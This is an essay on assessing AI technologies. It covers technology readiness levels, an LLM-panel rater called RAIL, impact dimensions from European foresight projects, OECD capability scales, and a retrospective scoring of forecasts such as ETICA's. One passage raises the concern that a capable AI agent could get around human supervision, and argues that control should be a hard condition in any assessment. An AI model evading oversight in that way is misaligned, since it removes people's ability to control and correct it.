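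The forecast for translation was too pessimistic. It was that high-quality automatic translation of any kind of text would remain a "utopia" in the short and medium term, with novels as the clearest case. In November 2025 Amazon began offering self-published authors automatic translations of their books. This doesn't show that the translations are good, so the forecast may still be partly right about quality. But a rater who looks for products in use would no longer put this technology at TRL 1.

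They also put learning from demonstration at TRL 2, imagining a system that watches a few examples of a task in any line of work, say in a sales office or a newspaper, and then does it reliably. They expected no breakthrough in the near term, partly because they thought it might need symbolic representations of knowledge, which researchers had been exploring for decades. General-purpose models have since learned to follow a handful of written examples in almost any field, by a different route that the forecasters had not considered. Whether these models do the tasks reliably is still debatable.

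The virtual assistant is the most interesting case because its readiness was charted for three dates. An assistant that answers spoken questions on many subjects was at TRL 1 to 3 around 2000, 3 to 7 by about 2010 and 7 to 9 by 2020. A more advanced assistant, which could discuss any topic, learn its user's habits and act without being asked, was at TRL 1 to 3 in 2020.

At the same speed, this assistant would have reached TRL 7 to 9 around 2040. But ChatGPT could discuss almost any topic by the end of 2022, and later versions could remember users' preferences and carry out tasks on a schedule. Neither edition extrapolated to 2040. Both said that the advanced assistant might move up quickly because companies were investing so much. This was right, but it was based on the investment and not on the chart, whose line fell steeply for this technology.

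The 2020 edition also named four technologies whose charts suggested they could be highly transformative in the short or medium term: speech recognition, face recognition, text recognition and self-driving cars. The 2022 edition repeated the sentence without the examples. Language models were not on the 2020 list and had no chart of their own that year, even though GPT-3 had already been released.

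This omission points to a weakness of the method, which rates each technology separately, as if each advanced independently. Then one technique, the large language model, advanced translation, assistants, expert systems and learning from examples at about the same time. An assessor with a dozen separate charts would have had trouble predicting this. Asking which techniques several of the technologies had in common would have been more useful.

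### Can a general system be ready?

The main finding in 2022 was that narrow AI systems could reach high readiness levels, but more general ones could not yet. More than a billion people now use AI, most of them through general-purpose models. If TRL 9 means that a system works in its final form under real conditions, these models have reached it, and the finding no longer holds as stated.

A weaker version of that finding is worth keeping, because in Hong's test at Epoch AI none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Against Epoch AI's standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks the models relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

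The two facts are compatible because a TRL depends on what the system has to do. TRL 8 requires a system to meet its specification. A chatbot that drafts a report for somebody to check meets a fairly easy specification. The specification is much harder if a model has to write the report as well as a good researcher, with nobody checking. On Epoch AI's evidence, a model used that way would be at about TRL 7, since people have tried it on real work and it has not met the specification. The tasks came from a single research organisation with high standards, so a company with more routine work might reach a different conclusion.

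Generality and quality are therefore separate requirements, and the chart has an axis only for generality. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues discussed this problem using the example of a face recognition system that scores 70% on a benchmark, where most of the errors might involve one kind of picture, such as blurred ones. They thought a benchmark score should be much higher, perhaps 99%, before it counts as evidence of a TRL. Open-ended work such as research often has no agreed way to calculate such a percentage, so an assessor has to state in words what standard the system must meet and who judges it.

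### Why readiness can fall

NASA's scale suits spacecraft parts well. Once engineers have shown that a valve works in a vacuum, an identical valve should work there too, and the valve should not change over the next year. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that neither assumption is safe for AI. They write about military systems, but most of their points apply elsewhere.

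An AI system's performance depends on how closely its surroundings resemble its training data. A model that recognises targets may do very well in clear weather but fail in fog, or work in the desert but struggle in the jungle. It could pass a demonstration in one operational setting, which is TRL 7, and fail in another. A single demonstration gives less information about an AI system than about a valve, because testers find it hard to tell in advance which conditions will make the AI system fail.

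Martínez-Plumed and colleagues put facial recognition at TRL 9 for checking people at a well-lit entrance. But tests by the American standards institute NIST found that the rate at which systems accepted the wrong person could differ by a factor of up to 100 between racial groups. The same product may therefore be ready for use with some groups and not others, which a single TRL doesn't show.

In March 2020 many face recognition systems became less useful almost overnight, although their software hadn't changed, because people started wearing medical masks that covered up to 60% of the face. The 2022 edition added a new level of generality for covered faces, at TRL 1 to 4, and left the other ratings alone. But a building manager whose entrance system had stopped recognising the staff would more naturally have said that its readiness had fallen.

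Readiness can also fall because the system itself changes. Browne and Bailey warn that a model that was ready when an army deployed it can become "un-ready" after retraining on new data. The problem is more common with general-purpose models, which suppliers replace within months.

The 2022 edition put driver assistance at TRL 9 even though some Tesla drivers had relied too much on Autopilot, with fatal results. Its reasons were that the product was well established on the market and that these drivers had misused it. This follows the wording of the scale, but an assessor who wants to predict what will happen on the roads also has to account for predictable misuse.

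### Readiness scales made for machine learning

Several researchers have tried to fix the scale. In *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (2022), Lavin and colleagues proposed ten levels, numbered 0 to 9. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) summarises them. Level 0 is theory, and level 1 covers experiments on sample data. By level 4 the model has to cope with the noisy data of a real application. At level 5 it becomes part of a larger workflow and researchers hand it over to product developers. Many projects fail at this stage. Level 9 requires continuing checks after launch for changes in the data and falling performance. Reviewers from several disciplines decide whether a project may move up a level.

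The most useful addition is the "switchback", a formal return to an earlier level. If the supplier replaced the model behind the tax office's chatbot, the chatbot would probably stay at TRL 9 on NASA's scale, since the office has used it for two years. With switchbacks, it would drop to whatever level the evidence for the new model supports, perhaps 4 or 5, until staff had tested it on the office's own questions.

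This rating is more accurate, but model changes could often lower it. If the supplier changes the model every three months and proper testing takes six weeks, the chatbot will be below level 9 nearly half the time. The office would have to accept that, test faster, or insist on keeping the old model for longer.

Browne and Bailey's proposal for military AI keeps the idea of stages but adds five criteria, each with a minimum standard:

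- alignment, meaning that the system pursues what its commanders intend and stays within the law
- justified confidence, based on tests in many different conditions, including hostile ones
- governance, such as independent audits, monitoring and a way to switch the system off
- data that represent the situations it will meet
- people who have learned how to use the system and when to doubt it

A commander with an urgent need could still deploy a system that falls short on one criterion, but would know about the gap. In an earlier study cited by Vasquez and colleagues, Browne and others found that commercial systems at TRL 9 could score as low as 1 on a scale of this kind.

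The criteria cover the weaknesses of the TRL scale quite well but are less good at producing consistent results. Browne and Bailey concede that judging alignment is partly a question of values and that an organisation can satisfy a governance check by filling in forms, and they give few numerical thresholds. Two officers could therefore agree on all the evidence about a drone and still disagree about whether it passes.

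### RAIL, an automatic rater

RAIL aims to make ratings more consistent by having a panel of language models assign them. Vasquez and colleagues at Mexico's Instituto Politécnico Nacional first combined the Joint Research Centre's method, the machine learning levels of Lavin and colleagues, and a third scheme into a single scale from 1 to 9. They then divided the rating work between several copies of one model, each with its own instructions.

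One copy reads a description of the project and gives it a level, *l*, according to the most realistic setting in which the system has demonstrably worked. Six others each look for one kind of problem, such as poor data or doubts about whether the developers may legally use the data. Each of the six sets a cap, *c*, which is 9 if the text mentions no problem, 6 for a moderate problem and 4 for a serious one. There is a further cap, *r*, of 7 for systems in a regulated field with no stated certification, and 9 otherwise. An ordinary program then takes the smallest number:

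level = min(*l*, *c*₁, …, *c*₆, *r*)

A last copy reviews everything and may lower the result but never raise it. For example, the panel gave one thesis project a provisional level of 7 because its author had put the model online for anyone to use, but a cap reduced the final level to 4.

Vasquez and colleagues tested RAIL on ten master's and doctoral theses from one institution. No expert had rated the theses, so there is no accuracy figure, but the comparison with other methods is still informative. When a single model rated the theses with instructions based on the Joint Research Centre's method, the mean was 6.2, and six of the ten got a 7. The mean was 4.7 with NASA's original definitions and 4.5 with RAIL. Averaging ordinal levels is questionable, but the pattern is also clear in the individual ratings.

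The 7s look too high. The model gave one to a thesis whose algorithm had reconstructed the shape of a single object with a real camera, even though its response included the caveat that one object was limited evidence. The high ratings may be due to the model or the prompt rather than the Joint Research Centre's method, which involves a good deal of reading and an expert review.

RAIL's lower ratings are more plausible for student projects, but its formula makes low ratings likely however ready a project is. The sample was also too uniform to test RAIL well. RAIL gave six of the ten theses a 5, so a program that always answered "5" would have matched it on those six and been within one level on three more. A fair trial would need projects from every level and several human experts rating them independently.

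Vasquez and colleagues cite one system that researchers did compare with experts, a chatbot that estimates ordinary TRLs. Its estimates matched the experts' on four of eight prototypes and were one level off on three others. Eight prototypes is a very small sample, and a one-level difference can decide whether a project is funded.

### Rating a factory robot

Careful raters could disagree about the readiness level shown by a recent trial. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, a model for controlling robots. In what the company called a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate.

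The robot was a prototype working on a production line in a car factory, which fits TRL 7. That seems the best rating for the narrow task of packing these parts. A cautious rater might choose 6 if the robot worked on a section of the line set aside for the trial, since that would be closer to a relevant environment than an operational one. A hasty rater might choose TRL 3 because its name is almost the same as the phrase "proof of concept", but that level describes laboratory experiments.

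Whether the robot is close to TRL 8 depends on what the factory requires. A 96% success rate means one failure in 25 attempts. If a worker notices each failure and can fix it in a few seconds, that may be acceptable. But if the figure applies to single parts and a box holds ten of them, only about two-thirds of the boxes would be free of errors (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66, assuming the errors are independent).

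Raters would disagree most about generality. People are interested in humanoid robots because they might do many jobs, and packing one set of parts is weak evidence for that. A rater who takes the technology to be "a robot that can do most manual work in a factory" might put it at TRL 3 or 4 based on the same trial. RAIL's rules rate a project at the generality it claims, so they would have the same effect if Google's description claimed such a wide range. If the description claimed only the packing task, RAIL would presumably return 7, the highest level its formula allows without a stated certificate in a regulated field such as industrial machinery.

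Two competent people could therefore rate this robot 4 and 7 while agreeing on all the facts. Their ratings would be much closer if they first wrote down the task, the factory, the model version and the maximum acceptable failure rate. They would also need to know how long the trial lasted and how often staff had to step in. If Google later replaced the model, they would have to rate the robot again.

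## The dimensions on which a technology is assessed

A readiness level for the factory robot doesn't measure what happens to the workers who used to pack the parts or who pays if the robot injures someone. Assessors cover such effects by working through their list of dimensions.

### Four lists

TechEthos, the European project that sorted about 150 technologies into families, used five dimensions of impact. *TechEthos technology portfolio* (Buchinger, Kinegger and colleagues, 2022) describes how the project's partners agreed on these dimensions and divided them into nine criteria. The criteria for industrial and economic impact are novelty, relevance across industries, and interest from industry and investors. Those for ethical impact are the effect on ethical principles and the need for new guidance. Those for public impact are the effect on people's lives and the effect on broad challenges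 such as poverty. Policy impact and legal impact have one criterion each.

Some of these criteria do not measure a technology's effects. For example, "policy impact" measures how much attention a technology already gets from governments, which the team estimated partly by counting EU research projects. A technology that governments had overlooked would score low even if it was about to change how governments work.

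The earlier European project ETICA evaluated its technologies from the viewpoints of technology assessment, ethics, gender and law. ITAS's *ETICA*, a page from the Karlsruhe institute that led the evaluation, also mentions a special focus on the newer EU member states. The four viewpoints correspond more closely to kinds of specialist than to kinds of effect, since a lawyer and a gender scholar might both study the same surveillance camera.

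In the fourth of the seven steps in SIENNA's method, Brey and colleagues identify a technology's social, environmental and economic impacts. They analyse the ethical issues only afterwards. This separates impacts from ethical issues more clearly than the TechEthos list, on which an assessor could count the same job losses as economic, public and ethical.

Health technology assessment, which helps public health services decide which treatments to pay for, has a more detailed list. EUnetHTA, a network of European agencies, developed its Core Model so that countries could reuse each other's assessments. The model has nine domains: the health problem, the technology's technical characteristics, safety, clinical effectiveness, costs, ethics, organisation, patients and society, and law. EU countries have begun to assess the first four jointly for some new medicines and leave the other five to each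 national system. A drug works much the same across countries, but its cost and its effect on hospital routines may differ.

| | TechEthos | ETICA | SIENNA | Core Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Own heading | No separate heading | Own heading | Costs |
| Social | "Public" | Gender | Own heading | Patients and society |
| Ethical | Own heading | Own heading | Separate, later steps | Own heading |
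| Legal | Own heading | Own heading | Separate analysis | Own heading |
| Environmental | Under ethical and public | No separate heading | Own heading | Under safety |
| Whether it works | No heading | No heading | No heading | Effectiveness and safety |

All four projects covered ethics, law and at least some social effects. Bhalla et al. (2025) still see a need for a coherent framework that suits a broader range of technologies.

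Only the Core Model has headings for whether the technology works. The other three projects studied technologies with few finished products to test, so they had to concentrate on what would follow if the technology succeeded. Their dimensions are therefore incomplete for AI, because many of its harms occur when it fails.

### From scores to a ranking

An assessor who has to choose between technologies needs some way to combine the dimensions. TechEthos took its approach from multi-criteria decision analysis. In the simplest version, the assessor gives each technology a score *s* on each dimension, multiplies it by a weight *w* for the importance of that dimension, and adds the results:

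total = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*₅*s*₅

The weights add up to 1. The TechEthos scale runs from very low (1) to very high (5), and a high score means a large effect, whether good or bad. The total therefore ranks technologies by how much attention they deserve, not by how desirable they are.

Suppose an assessor scores two invented technologies on the five TechEthos dimensions.

| | Economic | Ethical | Public | Policy | Legal | Total, equal weights | Total, half the weight on economic |
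|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.63 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.2 | 2.75 |

With equal weights of 0.2, B comes first. If the economic dimension gets a weight of 0.5 and the others 0.125 each, A's total is 5 × 0.5 + 9 × 0.125 = 3.63, and A comes first. The order changes when the economic weight passes about 0.29, so two assessors who agreed on every score could easily disagree about which technology to study if their weights differed slightly.

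An assessor can also change the weights without noticing. If the assessor averaged the nine TechEthos criteria instead of the five dimensions, and gave each criterion its dimension's score, A would score higher, 3.22 to 3.0. This is only because the economic dimension has three criteria, while policy and legal impact have one each.

The numbers assigned to the ratings are another hidden choice. "Very high" ranks above "high", but nobody has established that it is exactly one unit more. If "very high" counted as 8 instead of 5, A would win even with equal weights.

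An assessor can justify a set of weights by the purpose of the assessment. A ministry of labour has a reason to emphasise employment, and a data protection office has a reason to emphasise privacy. It also helps to calculate the ranking with several plausible sets of weights. If the same technology always comes first, the choice of weights hardly matters. Otherwise, the decision makers should know that they are choosing between values.

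The TechEthos team put its scores in a matrix for discussion. According to Porcari and colleagues, the final selection relied on three of the nine criteria: the need for ethical guidance, interest from industry, and the effect on societal challenges. This in effect gave the other six a weight of zero at this stage. The emphasis on guidance is easy to justify, since the project's purpose was to write ethical guidelines, but the absence of a legal criterion is harder to justify because guidelines that conflict with the law are of limited use.

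### What the TechEthos experts answered

TechEthos surveyed outside experts on five of the nine criteria. The partners invited about 300 people in May 2021, and 77 from 21 countries completed the survey, just over half of them academic researchers. Respondents chose their fields and rated the technology families in them, out of 16 in total, on the five-step scale. The team then took the median rating.

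On every question, most families had a median of "high". Buchinger and colleagues took this to confirm that they had shortlisted the right families, but it also means the survey did little to distinguish the families from one another.

Some medians do not show how widely experts disagreed. Of the 43 experts who rated the effect of quantum technologies on people's lives, 10 chose "low", 13 "medium", 9 "high" and 11 "very high". The median was "medium", although fewer than a third of the experts chose it.

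"Cognitive technologies", a family that included chatbots and language processing, was one of only two families with a median rating of "very high" both for its effect on ethical principles and for its need for new guidance. The experts gave these ratings about 18 months before the release of ChatGPT, so the result looks good in hindsight. But the family also included data mining and gesture recognition, and the experts may have been thinking of those.

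The team also interviewed six experts about the criteria, who pointed out that the ethical score depends heavily on the application. For example, the same family included both solar panels, which are not very controversial, and schemes to alter the climate, which are. Some also wanted survey respondents to state how confident they were and whether they meant short-term or long-term effects.

### What AI adds

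Generality, autonomy, reliability, misuse and loss of human control are the most obvious candidates for new dimensions. The first three are properties of a system, which testers can examine before anyone uses it, while the last two are ways it can lead to people being harmed. If a list mixes properties with effects, an assessor may count the same problem twice, for instance by marking a medical chatbot down once for being unreliable and again for misleading patients.

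| Possible addition | Kind | Nearest existing heading |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Property | Relevance across industries (TechEthos, economic) |
| Autonomy | Property | None |
| Reliability | Property | Effectiveness and safety (Core Model) |
| Misuse | Route to harm | Misuse (TechEthos, ethical) |
| Loss of human control | Route to harm | Human supervision and control (TechEthos, ethical) |

*AI Watch* plotted generality against readiness. The TechEthos criterion covers generality only partly, because it counts the industries that a whole family of technologies could affect, and a family of narrow tools could affect many. A general-purpose model is unusual because one system does the work of many tools, so a single fault can appear in all of its uses.

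Autonomy is how much a system does without a person deciding each step. The TechEthos guidance also lists "autonomy" as an ethical principle, alongside others such as freedom and privacy, but there it means people's ability to make their own choices. The two kinds of autonomy can conflict, since an agent that does more by itself may leave its user fewer decisions.

The TechEthos guidance included misuse and human control before ChatGPT was released, but they were two of more than two dozen items under ethical impact. If an assessor averaged the scores for these items, a top score on one of them would barely change the result.

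Adding scores into a total lets good scores offset bad ones, which is a serious weakness when assessing human control. Assessors have traditionally asked whether people have arranged enough supervision. With a capable AI agent, they also have to ask whether the agent could get around that supervision, which is not a concern with a car. If a loss of control could cause irreversible harm, good scores on other dimensions should not make up for it. It would make more sense to treat control as a condition that a system must meet than as one more number in the total.

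The International AI Safety Report 2026 sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as wider effects on jobs. It counts both unreliability and loss of control as malfunctions. These categories mainly describe how a harm comes about, whereas the TechEthos dimensions describe what it affects. For example, if criminals clone a voice to rob pensioners, the cause is malicious use, and the effects are economic and ethical and may require new laws. Assessors can combine the two lists by asking how each kind of cause affects each dimension.

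An older list fits the existing headings fairly well too. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, summarise a literature review by Weidinger and colleagues that found 21 risks of language models in six categories:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxic language
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation
- malicious uses
- harms from the interaction between people and computers, such as manipulation
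- harms from automation, unequal access and environmental costs

Most of these would fit under ethical or public impact. An assessor might still miss misinformation, because the TechEthos guidance does not mention it. Assessing AI therefore mainly requires a separate description of the system, along with more detail under a few of the existing headings.

### The OECD's capability indicators

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has developed scales for describing what AI can do. It released a trial version in June 2025. There are nine indicators, each based on a human ability:

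- language
- social interaction
- problem solving
- creativity
- metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and critical thinking
- knowledge, learning and memory
- vision
- manipulation of objects
- robotic intelligence

OECD staff also drafted an indicator of consciousness but left it out of this version.

Each scale has five levels, from problems that AI has already solved to performance that matches every aspect of the human ability. OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* defines a rating as the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably. Raters used test results where these existed and expert judgement elsewhere, notably for creativity and social interaction. More than 50 experts contributed over five years.

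The OECD's ratings, which date from November 2024, put AI systems between levels 2 and 3 on all nine scales. From about then to May 2026, the task horizon of the best models on METR's tests grew more than twentyfold, so the ratings are probably much too low now, at least for problem solving. The scales should stay useful for longer, because human abilities change little and the top level is fixed. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026.

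The indicators do not measure generality directly, because each rating describes the state of the art, which may be a chatbot on one scale and a robot on another. AI could reach level 4 on every scale without any single system being good at all nine abilities. The OECD suggests level 5 on every scale as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence, but this would also require one system to combine all nine abilities.

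The definition of each level includes reliability. This suits an employer who needs dependable work, but it is less suitable for judging misuse, because a fraudster whose AI writes a convincing message one time in five can send more messages. A capability may therefore be dangerous before it is reliable enough to raise the rating.

A 2026 OECD working paper compares the nine ratings with the abilities that each occupation requires, to show how AI may affect work over the next 5 to 10 years. The gap between the ratings and the required abilities is smallest for routine information processing and administrative work, and largest for jobs that need contextual judgement and responsibility. The paper states that the actual effects will also depend on adoption, regulation and how organisations change. Two countries with the same models and mix of jobs could still have very different levels of unemployment.

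The work of assessment could be divided much as it is for new medicines. Specialists would measure a model's properties once for everybody, and each country, hospital or school would assess the effects in its own setting.

### Assessing a model that has no fixed purpose

A checklist works well when the assessor knows who will use a product and what for. Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024), in *My Future with My Chatbot*, point out that a personal chatbot has no purpose fixed in advance. People use it in very different ways, and it is not obvious whose values an assessor should apply. Porcari and colleagues faced the same difficulty with new technologies in general and accepted that nobody can foresee all their applications.

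Predicting how people will use a technology was difficult before AI, too. Floridi and Strait (2020) recall in *Ethical Foresight Analysis* that people first expected the telephone to be used mainly for broadcasting music. The problem is worse for a general-purpose model, which has thousands of uses from the start.

The objection rules out giving such a model one score per dimension, because no single number can describe the legal impact of a language model that both translates menus and screens asylum claims. The dimensions can still be useful, since an assessor can ask about the legal effects of each use separately.

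One approach is therefore to assess each application separately. If a hospital wants a chatbot to summarise patients' notes, assessors can turn the Core Model's domains into specific questions. Staff can count how often the summaries contain made-up details, and lawyers can work out who is liable for those errors.

Brey's anticipatory ethics, which separates technologies, products and applications, helps assessors look for a wider range of effects by covering intended uses, unintended uses and collateral effects. Floridi and Strait illustrate these with powerful video-editing software meant for film professionals. Terrorists might use it to make propaganda, and if it became the industry standard, film-making might become too expensive for people on low incomes.

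Assessing AI one application at a time misses some harms, such as fraud, because fraudsters do not submit their plans for review. It also misses harms that come from many applications together, as when thousands of offices rely on one model and all make the same mistake at about the same time. To cover these, someone has to assess the model itself and how many people depend on it.

### Asking many people

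Another reply is to collect possible effects from a large and varied group, because people know things about their own lives that experts may overlook. In 2023, Kieslich and colleagues asked residents of EU countries to write stories of about 300 words on how generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) could harm the news five years later. The writers were 52 news consumers, 52 content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and 52 information technology workers. Each story was to be set where the writer lived, with a main character from the writer's own group.

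The researchers removed 20 of the 156 stories because they were off topic and another 17 because they suspected an AI had written them. They removed a story as suspected AI writing if it met at least two of four criteria: a detection program rated it as probably AI-generated, the writer took less than 20 minutes, the writer read the instructions in under two minutes, or the story read like ChatGPT's work. The researchers then looked for recurring effects in the remaining 119 stories.

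All three groups raised job losses. Only news consumers raised mental harm and the use of artists' work without permission, and only technology workers raised freedom of expression. Consumers and content creators mentioned competition from AI and lost income in their stories, but technology workers did not. With about 40 stories per group, these differences could partly be chance, but they suggest that a panel of developers would have produced a shorter list.

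The stories mostly added detail under existing headings. The researchers found 16 specific problems with the quality of news, including clickbait, superficial reporting and blurred lines between journalism and advertising. A general checklist would probably have had at most one entry for all of these.

The instructions may have influenced the results. Before writing, participants read that generative AI has problems with accuracy, attribution and bias, and all three then appeared in the stories. The task also asked only for negative effects, so the study can't show whether people expected more harm than good. Most participants were white and well educated, and all reported speaking fluent English.

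The 2024 study of personal chatbots corrected the one-sidedness by letting its 106 participants in the United States write about either desirable or undesirable effects. Participants then explained why these effects mattered to them. Their explanations give some evidence about which dimensions people care about, which could help an assessor choose weights.

Neither study estimates how likely any effect is. A harm described in one story may be more probable than one described in fifty. The method is useful for finding applications and effects to examine, but the assessor needs other evidence to rank them.

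### What the review of ethical foresight found

Floridi and Strait, whose research Facebook partly funded, compared six approaches to predicting the ethical problems of new technology. They looked for the most commonly cited ones in early 2018:

- collecting predictions from a crowd, as in the Delphi method or prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes
- technology assessment
- ethical technology assessment, a continuing dialogue with developers
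- techno-ethical scenarios, which also consider how a technology may change people's morals
- ETICA
- Brey's anticipatory ethics

Ethical technology assessment uses a checklist of nine concerns, including privacy, sustainability, international relations, and "control, influence and power". Floridi and Strait note Brey's criticism that the checklist is not exhaustive. They add that any such list depends on the moral framework behind it, so one based on Christian values might differ from one based on European values. They recommend applying several ethical theories, which should reveal more issues but does not settle which matter most.

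They also found that the methods do not account for which company makes a technology. Facebook's dating service raised questions that a small company's would not have, because Facebook already held so much other data about its users. The same reasoning applies to a general-purpose model that a company adds to software people already use.

The review judged the methods mainly on how practical and thorough they were. Floridi and Strait say that successful methods predict small, local moral changes more reliably than changes in society's principles. This is plausible, but they give no success rates. The review therefore offers little evidence that using a longer list, or any list, makes forecasts more accurate.

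Their most relevant finding for AI is that ethical foresight tends to fail as a one-off exercise because circumstances keep changing. Repeating a full assessment takes time and money, and companies that want to launch quickly have a reason to avoid it. A record of the system's properties could make repeat assessments quicker and cheaper. If a new model in the tax office's chatbot is more reliable but no more autonomous, staff can start with the questions about errors and how far people rely on the answers. If the supplier has also enabled it to change taxpayers' records, staff should reassess the legal questions and human control before putting it into use.

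## Foresight studies that listed AI among other technologies

Since 2011, several research projects have surveyed many technologies at once and included AI as one or a few entries. Like other technology assessments, they set a time horizon, usually applied some test of maturity, and listed possible effects. ETICA's forecast period ends in 2026, so its forecasts can now be given a final score. The later projects look ahead to about 2040, so any score for them is interim.

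### How to score a list

A foresight project can name the right technology but misjudge when it will arrive, or get both right but miss its effects on people. The technology named, its timing and its effects therefore need separate scores.

A study succeeds at naming a technology if one of its entries clearly covers something that came into wide use during the period. Narrow entries such as "chatbots" deserve more credit than broad ones because they could easily have turned out wrong. "Artificial intelligence" would have been a safe choice for a list of computing technologies in almost any year since the 1960s.

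A forecast's date can be scored only if the forecast names an event that others would recognise. "Widespread spoken translation within ten years" is just about checkable, but "increased use of drones" is too vague because any increase would satisfy it. The score also depends on the margin of error allowed. If a 2018 forecast predicted a product for 2038 and it arrived in 2022, the forecast would be correct under Kott and Perconti's rule, but its date would be too late under Fye and colleagues' 30% margin.

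A forecaster gets credit for predicting an effect only if they say what will change and for whom. A heading such as "privacy" identifies an area for an assessor to examine, but it is not a prediction.

### ETICA's list of eleven

ETICA ran from 2009 to 2011. According to its *Final Report Summary*, the team looked 10 to 15 years ahead because that is roughly how long a technology takes to go from early research to wide use. Anything that would affect many people by then should already have been in a laboratory. The researchers therefore read government research plans and publications from research institutions, and they stopped when further documents yielded no new technologies. Reaching that point shows only that more documents of the same kind would have added little. Other kinds, such as the press reports or fiction that Stahl mentions as possibilities, might have added more.

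The team merged its findings into about 20 entries, then cut these to 11 after consulting outside experts. Stahl's *How to Address Ethics of Emerging ICTs* reports the ranking, which combined how likely each technology was to come into existence with how likely it was to raise ethical debate.

| Rank in 2011 | Technologies | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ambient intelligence | Connected homes are common, but many devices do not work together |
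| 2 | Augmented and virtual reality | Headsets are on sale, mostly for games and specialist work |
| 3 | Future internet | Too vague to check |
| 4 | Robotics, AI and affective computing | AI is in mass use; the other two are much less common |
| 5 | Neuroelectronics, bioelectronics and human-machine symbiosis | Mostly medical implants and trials |
| 6 | Cloud computing | A standard way to run software, including AI models |
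| 7 | Quantum computing | Still mainly a research technology |

Affective computing means systems that detect or imitate emotions. Ambient intelligence means surroundings full of connected devices that adapt to the people in them.

ETICA scores well on naming technologies, since AI, robotics and cloud computing all became more important, but anyone who had copied out the main research areas of computing in 2011 would have produced a similar list. The AI entry also gave no hint of which technique would matter. The current wave of AI started in 2012, a year after the project ended, when a neural network won an image recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up.

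The ranking was worse, because AI should have come first by either criterion. More than a billion people use it, and it has caused more ethical debate than anything else on the list. ETICA's technology assessors used AI as their example of hype because it had been through two "winters" after failing to meet exaggerated expectations. They did not dismiss it, though, and added that hype can distract from a technology's promising core. Their caution was reasonable given AI's history, but that history was a poor guide once researchers had far more data and computing power.

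ETICA's ethicists judged technologies partly by whether they might conflict with the values of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They rated robotics "very" likely to become an ethical issue because it concerned human dignity, and rated AI one step lower, although the two shared fourth place in ETICA's ranking.

ETICA also underrated cloud computing, which it thought mostly repackaged old ideas and might remain restricted to certain applications or types of user. The ideas were mostly old, but the market did not stay that narrow, and most people now reach AI models through cloud services. ETICA was more accurate about quantum computing, which it expected to take more than about ten years to mature.

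### Why ambient intelligence came first

Ambient intelligence had an advantage over the other entries because it was broad enough to include several of them. The ETICA team wondered whether most of the list belonged under ambient intelligence.

Stahl defines ambient intelligence by features such as being embedded, interconnected, invisible, adaptive and personalised. The modern smart home has some of these features, and judged by sales alone, ETICA's forecast was right. *智能家居产业调研* (经济日报, 2026), a survey of the smart-home industry by China's Economic Daily newspaper, values the Chinese market at 888 billion yuan in 2025 and cites a forecast of more than 300 million devices shipped in 2026.

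Household devices have not connected well with each other. Manufacturers run closed systems, and one widely shared complaint was about needing seven apps for eight appliances. Apps that control several brands can often only switch devices on and off or dim the lights. Some products offer only timers and remote control, without any automated decision-making. The technology is not always invisible either. Customers complained about a kettle that would not boil water until they had connected it to an app.

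ETICA therefore identified a real market but expected its most ambitious features too early. Although the components arrived on time, getting rival companies to make them work together was a commercial problem that was hard to foresee from a list of technologies under research.

### What ETICA expected AI to do to people

Stahl combined the features of all 11 technologies to describe what life with them would be like. People would interact with machines in natural ways instead of through keyboards and screens. The machines would become less noticeable, build detailed models of their users and act without direct instructions. People who relied on them would give them a good deal of power.

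Some of this fits AI in 2026. People talk to it in ordinary language, and agents act with little supervision. But language models did not recede into the background. Most people first used them by deliberately opening a chat window and usually typing.

The strongest part of Stahl's work was his criticism of the documents he had read. He found that they treated people as predictable users with consistent needs, generally did not expect anyone to reject a technology, and presented society as a static background. He was right to think this a serious gap. In 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike partly to limit the use of AI in writing scripts.

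ETICA's list of ethical issues included intellectual property, persuasion, liability and unequal access, all of which are now subjects of dispute about AI. Its effects score is still modest because many of the issues applied to nearly every technology it covered. An official who read the list in 2011 would have learned that AI might raise questions about liability, but not that those questions would be more urgent for AI than for virtual reality.

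### SIENNA's outlook to 2038

Jansen, Broadhead and colleagues (2018), in *D4.1*, reviewed AI and robotics for the SIENNA project by reading the literature and interviewing experts. They looked 20 years ahead because they thought a longer horizon would be too speculative and a shorter one less useful. They set no minimum readiness for future applications and warned that some might never materialise.

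They delivered the review in April 2018, two months before OpenAI published its first GPT model. They correctly expected neural networks to keep advancing and language systems to move from set commands to natural conversation. But they described latent semantic analysis as a common method for processing language. This older technique treats words as similar if they occur in similar texts. Google researchers had already published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in June 2017.

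The review was organised by sector, from transport to agriculture, and listed chatbots separately as future tools for doctors, banks, insurers and shops. These entries were accurate, but the review did not mention that one model might do all four jobs. A reader who combined the entries would have expected many specialised products, each with its own timetable.

Four of the more specific forecasts are worth checking individually.

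Jansen and colleagues thought AI in the media sector would most likely become a co-creator and even the sole author of some films, music, art and stories. They didn't say when in their 20-year forecast period this would happen. By the end of 2022, anyone could get a picture or a story from a short written request. The forecast was right, but a reader who planned for this to happen in the 2030s would have been unprepared.

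For radiology, they did not expect full automation by 2038, but thought AI would provide a second check on images. AI now does this. Radiology is still not fully automated, although in 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received European certification for a program that reports on healthy chest X-rays without a radiologist. A forecast that radiology will not be fully automated can remain correct for years while AI takes over much of the work.

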